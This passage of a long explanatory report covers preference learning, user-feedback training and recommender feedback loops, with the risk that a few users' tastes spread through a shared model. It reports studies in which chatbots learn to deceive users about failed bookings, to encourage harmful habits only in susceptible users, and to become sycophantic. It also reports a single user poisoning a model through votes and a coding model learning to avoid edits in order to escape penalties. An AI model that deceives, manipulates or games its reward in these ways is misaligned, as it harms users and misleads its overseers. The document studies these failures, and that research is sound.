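Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a large s, because it sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats good ones.

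The researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, where annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained the reward model without labels showing which criterion applied. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that something unrecorded is affecting the annotators' choices.

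The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. A version of the new method that spreads probability over fixed score levels did so in 32% of cases when answers were ranked by their mean score. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile, a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers, which could also count against any answer that divides people, including a blunt one.

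The method also does not recover how strongly people feel. In the example with the warning, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the formula gives a probability above one half only if m_A is larger than m_B. The normal version would therefore still give A the higher mean, although B is better on average.

To correct this, a developer needs information that the choices don't contain. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording how long people take to choose. It uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up to a threshold, and does so faster when the preference is stronger. The people who need the warning would tend to pick B quickly, while the others would take longer to pick A. If everyone has the same threshold, the method recovers the average preference even when each person is anonymous and makes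 only one choice. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards, but not on assistants' answers, where people would probably spend much of the time reading. Standard preference datasets do not yet record these times.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct DPO by linking each comparison to another one by the same person. But an exact correction needs feedback from every type of user on every comparison, and it can use only the comparisons on which all the types agree.

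### Several acceptable answers

Asking people to pick the better answer can also hide that they would accept either one. Malaysians might date their country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three people. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the others, and the paper argues that a larger or more diverse pool of annotators would not prevent this.

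The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in the discarded answers. For example, one answer about using Malay in a private company won support because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

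The criticism also applies more to some training methods than to others. Majority voting, one of the methods Ali and colleagues compared, discards the runner-up. A Bradley-Terry model gives nearly equal scores to two answers that win equally often, so the assistant can still use both. But the scores don't indicate whether people thought both answers were good or both were bad.

### When there is only one annotator

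Choices from a narrow set of answers mislead a developer in the same way whether one person or a million people make them. Making a single annotator pick one answer can also hide the others they find acceptable. In 70% of their individual judgments, the Malaysian participants accepted more than one of the three answers. A majority vote, however, can discard a minority's view only when there are several annotators.

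In Dumoulin and colleagues' simulations, the model learned to serve lukewarm coffee only when the tastes for iced and hot coffee came from two different annotators. When one annotator was happy with either, the model learned to serve both and avoid the lukewarm kind. But someone who wants only iced coffee in summer and only hot coffee in winter would produce the same data as those two annotators if nobody recorded the season. Siththaranjan and colleagues count such unrecorded circumstances as hidden context too, along with lapses of judgment and changes in the instructions.

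The blunt user could create the same problem alone if she wanted caveats only when she had time to read them. The reward model could learn that she wants caveats about medicine but not about her own field, because its input includes the topic of her question. But the input doesn't show whether she was in a hurry. Storing an anonymous number for each annotator would let a developer separate the two coffee drinkers, but not the blunt user's hurried choices from her unhurried ones.

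## How a few users' feedback changes a model shared by all

A developer decides which answers its annotators compare, but users vote on answers to their own questions. Suppose the blunt user gives a thumbs-up to a summary of her lease that leaves out the caveats. If the developer trains the shared model on that vote, another user who asks about a lease may get fewer caveats.

### From one vote to another person's answer

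Her vote leaves a record of one prompt, one answer and a thumbs-up. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a training method for records like this, which contain no second answer to compare. It starts from how much more probable the answer has become during training:

r = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

After a thumbs-up, KTO adjusts the weights to reduce 1 − sigmoid(β(r − z)), which raises r, the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its old one. After a thumbs-down, it lowers r. Here z measures how far the model has moved from its old behaviour overall, and β sets the strength of the pull back towards that behaviour. Further votes for the same answer have less and less effect. If z is 0 and β is 1, an answer that is already 20 times as probable as before gets only 18% of its initial push. If β is 0.1, it still gets 98%.

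A simplified model shows how this change in the shared weights spreads to other prompts. Suppose the assistant represents each prompt x as a list of numbers φ(x), and the log-odds of a blunt answer are w·φ(x), the sum of those numbers after multiplying each by a weight. A vote on prompt x changes the weights w by s·φ(x), where s is the size of the push. The log-odds for another prompt, x′, then change by

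s × φ(x)·φ(x′)

If every list has length 1, the product φ(x)·φ(x′) is 1 for two prompts that the assistant represents identically and 0 for two that have nothing in common.

Suppose the model starts out giving blunt answers 20% of the time, and each of her votes adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a blunt answer. One vote raises the share to 20.2%, which nobody would notice. If s stays constant, 300 votes on nearly identical prompts raise it to 83%. A stranger would then get a blunt answer 73% of the time if their prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to hers, and 25% of the time if the similarity is 0.1.

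Votes from people who like caveats subtract from this total if their prompts resemble hers. Votes on unrelated prompts hardly affect it, because the product is close to zero. So if training passes once through all the votes, a million votes about recipes do little to reduce the effect of her 300 votes about leases. They would reduce it if the developer fixed the amount of training and drew votes at random, because hers would be drawn less often.

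### How far one determined user can reach

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) tested whether one user who can only write prompts and vote could teach a shared model something false. That user's votes made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples. Before training, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accepted a claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it accepted the claim in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the test. The higher figure came from votes on prompts closer to the test question, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%.

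In a second test, on false financial news, the success rate was still 73% when the user's votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, a ratio the paper gives as 1 to 100. The model accepted the false news 34% of the time without any of the user's votes, so the votes account for only part of that rate. The success rate depended mainly on the number of these votes, not their share of the data. The researchers suggest this is because the user's votes all push the model the same way, while ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated directions.

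The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The invented animal did not appear in its answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% came from this user. It appeared in 16% of answers when the user supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples. With DPO instead of KTO, the rates were about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. But an insecure coding habit appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after just 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new concept.

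This user chose every prompt and vote to serve one purpose, and the model was small and had none of the safeguards a company might add. An honest user with the same number of votes would spread them over many subjects and sometimes contradict herself. The experiment therefore gives only a rough upper limit on how much an honest user's quirks could change a model like this.

It is hard to say how far below that limit the blunt user would fall. Assistants can already be blunt, so her preference resembles the coding habit more than the invented animal. But many people would vote for caveats, whereas nobody voted against the animal. Her taste is most likely to spread on subjects where she is almost the only voter, unless the developer caps the weight of any one user's votes.

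### A minority the model learns to recognize

A model shared by all users can also learn to treat a few of them differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or smoking. Some were susceptible, meaning they rated the therapist highly when it encouraged the habit.

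When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the minority shrank. The model used details about the user in the prompt to tell the two groups apart, rather than overgeneralizing and encouraging everybody to gamble because a few people had liked it. In most of the tests, these details described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist. An arbitrary detail also worked, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster when susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue.

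The model made more mistakes when it had less information about the user. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others. That 20% is overgeneralization, so the same kind of training can produce both errors. If the blunt user writes in clipped sentences, a shared model might learn to be blunt with everyone who writes that way, including a beginner in a hurry.

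A model can harm a small group of users while its average behaviour looks fine. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model harmed all of them but nobody else, 98% of its conversations would be acceptable, and a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible user. Standard tests are even less likely to reveal the problem, because their prompts rarely contain the details that trigger the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues found no difference from the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

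They also tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot booked tickets with a tool that failed. Filtering stopped it from lying that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

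Williams and colleagues chose the 2% and instructed the simulated users how to react, so the figure doesn't estimate how many real people are susceptible. A group's share of the training data can also differ from its share of users. In the experiments, only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations received a thumbs-up. Under such a rule, an especially enthusiastic 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples.

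### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

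The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Users' votes became one of several reward signals, alongside signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes may therefore have had more effect by weakening that signal than through their own strength.

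OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the votes were a poor guide.

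This case is good evidence that votes can affect everyone, but weak evidence that a few users' votes can. OpenAI gives no figures for how many people voted or how much weight their votes carried. If people widely prefer responses that agree with them, collecting votes from more people would not have helped.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add an optional early trial for some releases, and weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions. Since one default could not suit everyone, it planned to let users choose between several personalities. It did not promise in either of its accounts to stop training on votes.

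### When narrow training has broad effects

Training on one subject can also change a model's answers on others that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

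Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how training on a narrow subject affects a model's behaviour on other subjects. They trained eight open models separately on each of 13 narrow datasets, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so narrow training alone did not explain the increase, and the content of the answers mattered. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment also differed a lot in which behaviours had changed.

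How the training data frame an answer also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the earlier finding that broad misalignment largely disappeared when the original researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The paper traces the misalignment to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which exist before the narrow training begins and are common to four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%.

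The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before narrow training to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study the phenomenon as generalization from training data, and examines how similarly models represent different data. This fits the simplified model above, in which two prompts that look unrelated to a person can be close together for the assistant. But Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question, because each explanation is based on different models and data.

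The results with the controls are reassuring for the blunt user, because they suggest that training on decent answers to a narrow set of prompts doesn't usually make a model malicious. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which data that looked harmless item by item, including aesthetic preferences, produced emergent misalignment. Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and fitting a model to one person carries the same risk. A benchmark of bad behaviour also doesn't measure whether a harmless taste has spread.

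A taste might spread further if it shows up in many subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects increased the broad effect. If tastes behave the same way, 300 votes for bluntness about leases, recipes and travel would make the assistant blunter in general than 300 votes about leases alone. However, the narrow datasets in this research contain one kind of example, while a developer would mix her votes with millions of others.

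### Models that keep training on their users

Some systems now learn continually from users' reactions, without needing anyone to click a feedback button. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, this way. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In trials, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

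One programmer probably has little influence on Composer. Each round of training uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user interactions, and Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress. A decision to keep an edit is also better evidence than a click, as is the choice of which draft to send. But large batches don't correct a fault in the reward. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, and it edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The company is also exploring versions for particular organizations, which would keep one firm's habits from affecting other firms but give each programmer more influence over the model their colleagues use.

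Other methods learn from what users write next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and recalculate how probable each word of its earlier answer would have been given that message. Training then makes the model more likely to use words whose probability rose and less likely to use words whose probability fell. In one example, a user asks for a more direct answer, and the model learns to drop the filler. They prove, under idealized assumptions, that each update moves the model towards what that particular user wants.

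If the blunt user's request for directness updates shared weights instead of a model for her alone, it slightly changes everyone's answers. Many such updates together can still improve the model. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B improved on every test, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Most users would presumably share many of the complaints, such as that an answer ignored the requested format. Results elsewhere are less consistent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from the content of users' reactions helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

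Giving each person a separate model keeps quirks from spreading, but other users' feedback then can't correct a misreading. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes personal agents that learn online from their users' replies and corrections. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when such learning continues for weeks. Very small models worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. In one version, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction. It counted polite thanks for failed attempts as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training.

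A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five models stayed close to the best achievable performance for two weeks, then declined because they had too few examples to learn from. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had done the task. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). In a shared model, blunter users could offset one customer's politeness, but not if most customers were just as polite.

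## What recommender systems show about narrow feedback

Online shops, video sites and social networks have learned from individual behaviour for decades. Their recommender systems, which choose the products, films or posts to show each person, train on what people buy, watch and click. Like a chatbot trained on votes, they get the most data from their keenest users, and they record reactions only to items they have shown.

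### How one person's purchases reach another person

Collaborative filtering predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of other people. In a common version, the system gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, write the prediction as

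score = user vector · item vector

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A user with the vector (2, −1) and a book with the vector (1, 0.5) have a score of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. Nobody decides what the numbers mean. The system fits them to the record of who bought what, and one of them might end up measuring how practical a book is and how much a person likes practical books. Some personalized reward models for assistants borrow this formula.

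Each user has a separate vector, but everyone shares the item vectors, and this is where a heavy user's tastes enter. In a standard fitting method, a purchase moves the book's vector a small step in the direction of the buyer's vector. If the blunt user has the vector u and the step has size s, the book's vector changes by s·u. The book's score for a stranger with the vector v then changes by

s × u·v

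The score rises for people whose tastes resemble hers and falls for people with opposite tastes. A Bradley-Terry model with no term for the person would raise it for everyone.

A buyer's effect on a book's vector, the list of numbers the system uses to describe it, depends on how many other people bought the book. One buyer among 1,000 hardly changes the vector, but one among three supplies a third of the evidence about what kind of book it is. Someone who buys 400 obscure books can therefore strongly influence who sees them. The vectors are also short, so the fitting process uses the available numbers for whatever differences explain the most purchases. If heavy buyers differ mainly in the subjects they like and occasional buyers in how much detail they want, the system may end up with no number for detail.

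### When a few people supply most of the data

In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how well recommenders serve people who use them less. They trained four algorithms on Amazon data from 1996 to 2014 on beauty, grocery and health products. Then they compared the results for the 5% of users who had the most recorded interactions with those for the other 95%. Among 14,681 grocery users, fewer than 3% had 30 or more interactions in the training data.

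For each user, the algorithm was given a list that mixed products the person had chosen with 100 random ones, and it had to pick out the chosen products. The researchers scored its top ten picks by F1, which combines the share of picks that were right with the share of right answers found. On groceries, a neural network called NeuMF scored 36.0% for the most active users and 12.5% for everyone else.

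Part of this gap comes from the measure. If a person has only one real product in the test, at most one of the ten picks can be right, so F1 cannot exceed 18%. With three real products, it can reach 46%. But the gap was also large, 68% versus 36%, on another measure that has no such ceiling because it compares each ranking with the best possible one.

Li and colleagues then re-ranked the recommendations to limit the difference in F1 between the two groups. F1 rose to 15.0% for less active users and fell to 20.8% for the most active. Because the less active group is much larger, overall F1 rose from 14.5% to 15.5%. A shop could not copy this method exactly, because calculating F1 requires knowing what people went on to choose.

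*Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), a survey, concludes from results like these that active users dominate the models. A simpler explanation is that a system knows less about people who buy less. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) offers better evidence of dominance. Its method gives highly active users less weight during training, which adds no information about anyone else, yet recommendations improved for the 1,000 least active users in every dataset, and for the other users too. The paper attributes this to the shared vectors having overfitted to the most active users.

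But heavy users do not all like the same things. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) divides users in three datasets by how active they are and by whether they prefer popular or obscure items. In data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, the more active half of users supplied about 80% of the interactions, with 41% coming from those who preferred popular items and 39% from those who preferred obscure ones. The paper proposes giving active users with obscure tastes more weight, so that the system recommends fewer things merely because they are popular. A developer who reduced every heavy user's weight would lose much of the evidence about obscure items.

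Unequal participation also differs in scale between recommenders and annotator pools. The most active 5% of those grocery users number more than 700, while about 20 crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's data in 2022. Among 700 people, personal quirks largely cancel out, but a taste common to people who shop a lot does not. The same would be true of people who vote often on a chatbot's answers.

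### A small loop, worked by hand

Suppose a website shows someone 200 articles a week. She likes cooking and gardening equally and opens half of the articles she sees on each. In the first week, the site happens to show her 110 articles about cooking and 90 about gardening, so she opens 55 and 45.

If the site divides what it shows her next week in proportion to her clicks, cooking stays at 55%. The split never corrects to reflect her lack of preference, but the error does not grow. A site that favours whatever is ahead will do worse. A simple way to represent this is to square the clicks before dividing up the week. Cooking then gets 55²/(55² + 45²) = 3,025/5,050, or 60%. She again opens half of what she sees, and the site squares the clicks again.

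The table shows how cooking's share changes under both rules. It also includes someone who slightly prefers gardening, opening 50% of the gardening articles and 47.5% of the cooking ones.

| Week | Proportional rule, no preference | Squaring rule, no preference | Squaring rule, slight preference for gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 62% |
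| 4 | 55% | 83% | 71% |
| 5 | 55% | 96% | 84% |

By week 5, the site shows the person with no preference almost only cooking. The person who prefers gardening also gets mostly cooking, because her preference is too weak to overcome the lead cooking gained by chance.

The site could avoid the mistake by dividing clicks by articles shown, since she opens half of each kind. To do this, it needs a record of what it showed her and enough articles of both kinds to estimate the rates. In week 5 it shows her only about eight gardening articles, so it would have to make the correction early or deliberately show her more.

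### Loops in simulations

In the worked example, the person's tastes never change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when recommendations also change what a person likes. They simulated one user and 100 items, showing five items at each of 5,000 steps. For about half the items, clicking made the user slightly more interested in that item and not clicking made the user slightly less interested. For the rest, the effect was reversed.

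Every system except the one that chose items at random soon narrowed its recommendations to about five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five. A system that knew the user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn them by experimenting. More accurate prediction therefore does not protect against this kind of loop. Continually trying items at random and adding new ones helped.

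These results depend heavily on the assumption that clicks and non-clicks keep pushing interest up or down without limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions of this kind, interest in an item drifts to an extreme if the system shows it forever. In their model, even random recommendations have this effect, but more slowly. They acknowledge that nobody can observe a real person's interests directly, so it is hard to check how often people behave this way.

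Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes under six recommenders, including one that chose at random and one that knew what each user would enjoy most. They measured the similarity of two users' behaviour as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained at every step on choices it had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without benefiting users. The users whom the recommendations served worst were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

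A majority can also change how a system represents a minority. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. Men supplied 75% of the ratings, mostly because there were more of them, though they also gave more ratings each (174 on average, against 144 for women). Over 20 simulated rounds, three algorithms recommended films, and the researchers added some of those films to each person's record. The women's records moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, while the men's moved slightly away from it. The women's records also ended up further from where they had started than the men's did.

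In this simulation, the system's record of each woman's taste changed, but her actual taste did not. Mansoury and colleagues warn that later recommendations may then miss what she really likes. But the simulated users chose films by their position in the list, whether or not the films appealed to them. Real users can skip a highly ranked film that doesn't appeal to them, which would slow the drift.

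Simulations based on different data also disagree about how much people converge. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of choices using records of Amazon purchases and of listening on Last.fm, a music service. It tested eight algorithms that retrained every month, and varied how many choices followed a recommendation, from none to all. Going from none to all more than doubled the similarity between Amazon users for three of the algorithms, while the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%. The concentration of demand on popular items grew more slowly over time.

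The researchers also found that each person's consumption became less varied over time, whatever share of their choices followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, four-fifths of their options were items already popular with them or with everyone, which would narrow their consumption even without a recommender.

### What happens on real platforms

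*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a feedback loop in a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company made videos in which celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the person's feed. People typically see about 400 videos a day, so this changed very little of what they saw. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

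The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher that week in the group with the boosted videos, and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the campaign corrected an old mistake. The system had seldom shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would enjoy them and didn't show them more. The campaign produced that evidence, and the system kept using it after the boost ended.

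This breaks the loop from the cooking example by showing people something the system would have left out. But the lasting changes in the feed were small. Over the next eight weeks, gaming videos rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and videos about books fell from 1.26% to 1.23%. The share for celebrity entertainment, where one might expect the largest gain, grew by only 0.6% of its earlier value. Users may also have changed, since they watched a larger share of what the system offered in almost every category. People who stay up until 3 a.m. may simply watch more gaming videos.

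Experiments in online shops have had mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which collaborative filtering led each customer to buy a wider range of products, while purchases across all customers became concentrated on fewer products. In another, people looked at a wider range of products, but the range they bought did not change significantly.

Recommender systems' effects on political attitudes look small, at least in the short run. Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site designed to look like YouTube, and found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on participants' attitudes (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Guess and colleagues (2023) changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for real users,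 and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) falls between these experiments and the simulations. It tested rankings that kept changing in response to what hundreds of participants did, and it reports that rewarding engagement increased extremism and polarization. Experiments that fix the recommendations in advance can't detect an effect that builds up as the system learns.

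The experiments on attitudes are good evidence that recommenders don't easily change what people believe. They are much weaker evidence about whether recommenders learn people's preferences correctly, which is what matters for an assistant. If a person's feed fills up with cooking while her attitudes stay the same, an attitude survey will find no effect, even though the system's estimate of her taste is badly wrong.

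### Clicks and stated preferences

A recommender can also misjudge someone whose behaviour it predicts perfectly, because people click on things they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. The site's main ranking predicted whether a person would reply to a post, share it, linger on it for two minutes or react in some other way. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the ten posts this ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

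People rated the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than posts from the plain chronological list, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random political post from the ranking would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 45% of the time. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The posts it chose also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and among political posts the difference was 0.75.

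Most of the participants' ratings were therefore little reason for the company to prefer its ranking, and their ratings of political posts were a reason against it. However, the differences are modest, and the study covers a single moment for each participant. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall.

Asking people what they want also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 posts by each person's answers, the result was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This may be partly because the small pool contained few civil posts from the other side. Breaking ties by ranking hostile posts last removed much of the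 hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied X, formerly Twitter, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They labelled the basic human values expressed in posts from 715 American users' feeds and examined how these values related to the posts' ranking. Their title attributes the mismatch to engagement itself, which they describe as at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold.

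In these studies, the system makes an error about one person at a time, treating what she does in a moment as what she wants in general. The error can extend to everyone when a platform trains shared parts of its model on the same clicks. Adding more users would not correct it if many of them share a habit they would rather not indulge. Thumbs-up votes may have made GPT-4o flattering in the same way.

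### From recommenders to assistants

Unlike ordinary RLHF, recommender systems record who chose what, which helps them avoid treating one user's preferences as everyone's. When a blunt user buys a terse manual, the system doesn't have to raise the manual's score for people unlike her.

That protection depends on having other users. A recommender can tell that her taste is unusual by comparing her record with thousands or millions of others, but an assistant that learns from a single principal has nothing to compare hers with. From one person's data, the factor formula cannot separate the person from the items. A system could set her vector to the single number 1 and give each book one number equal to her liking for it. This would fit her record perfectly, but the numbers meant to describe the books would describe her taste.

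If a second person joined the system, it could only represent his tastes as the first user's tastes multiplied by some number. With 0.5, the system would predict that he shares all her tastes half as strongly, and with −1, that he likes exactly what she dislikes. It could not represent someone who shares her taste for terse manuals but not her taste in novels until it learned new item vectors from both of them. An assistant is somewhat less limited, because its language model starts with some general knowledge of what people like.

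A feedback loop needs only one user, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. An assistant writes the answers that its user reacts to, so once it stops including caveats, the user has few chances to show that she would have valued one. Every answer she accepts then looks like more evidence that she doesn't want caveats.

Unlike people scrolling through a feed, who usually can't, she can tell the system in words what she wants. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms seldom learn people's stated preferences. An assistant, by contrast, receives requests all day, and one sentence asking for more warnings could undo weeks of narrowing. But she first has to notice that something is missing, and a summary of her lease that leaves out a warning gives her no sign of the omission.

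## When a preference from one situation is applied to others

Suppose the blunt user asks for a summary of her lease and says she wants no caveats. Her assistant saves "prefers answers without caveats". A month later, she asks whether she can take a new medicine with one she already takes, and the assistant leaves out a warning she needed. It has treated her choice about one document as a general trait. This is the same faulty inference as generalizing from her to everyone, except that it generalizes across one person's situations.

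### How a request becomes a trait

The mistake begins when a model extracts preferences from what the user has said or done. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) built profiles of real users by having a model read their conversations in 5,000-token chunks and add to a summary of each person as it went.

One action is usually weak evidence of a lasting taste. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built test users from more than a million records of social media activity. Each explicit action, such as a like, added one point to a possible preference, and their system recorded the preference as lasting only if it reached 20 points. Actions that only hinted at a taste, such as lingering on a post, added half a point, and a preference based on them needed 50. An interest tied to something temporary, such as a trip, needed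 only 3. A request in words is clearer than a like, so an assistant may need fewer examples, but one request about a lease doesn't show what the user wants in other situations.

The system then drops the context, so a user's request for "no caveats in this lease summary" becomes "prefers answers without caveats", which covers far more than she said.

When she sends a new request, the system looks for memories that resemble it. A common method represents the request and each memory as vectors and retrieves the memories with the highest cosine similarity:

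similarity = (q · h) / (|q| |h|)

Here q is the request's vector, h is the memory's, and |q| and |h| are their lengths. A system that always retrieves the top three memories will return three even if none is relevant. A memory can also be about the right subject but unsuitable for the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Both the request and the memory are about music, so the assistant may recommend fast tracks. If the system includes a profile in every conversation, the assistant sees the preference without this search.

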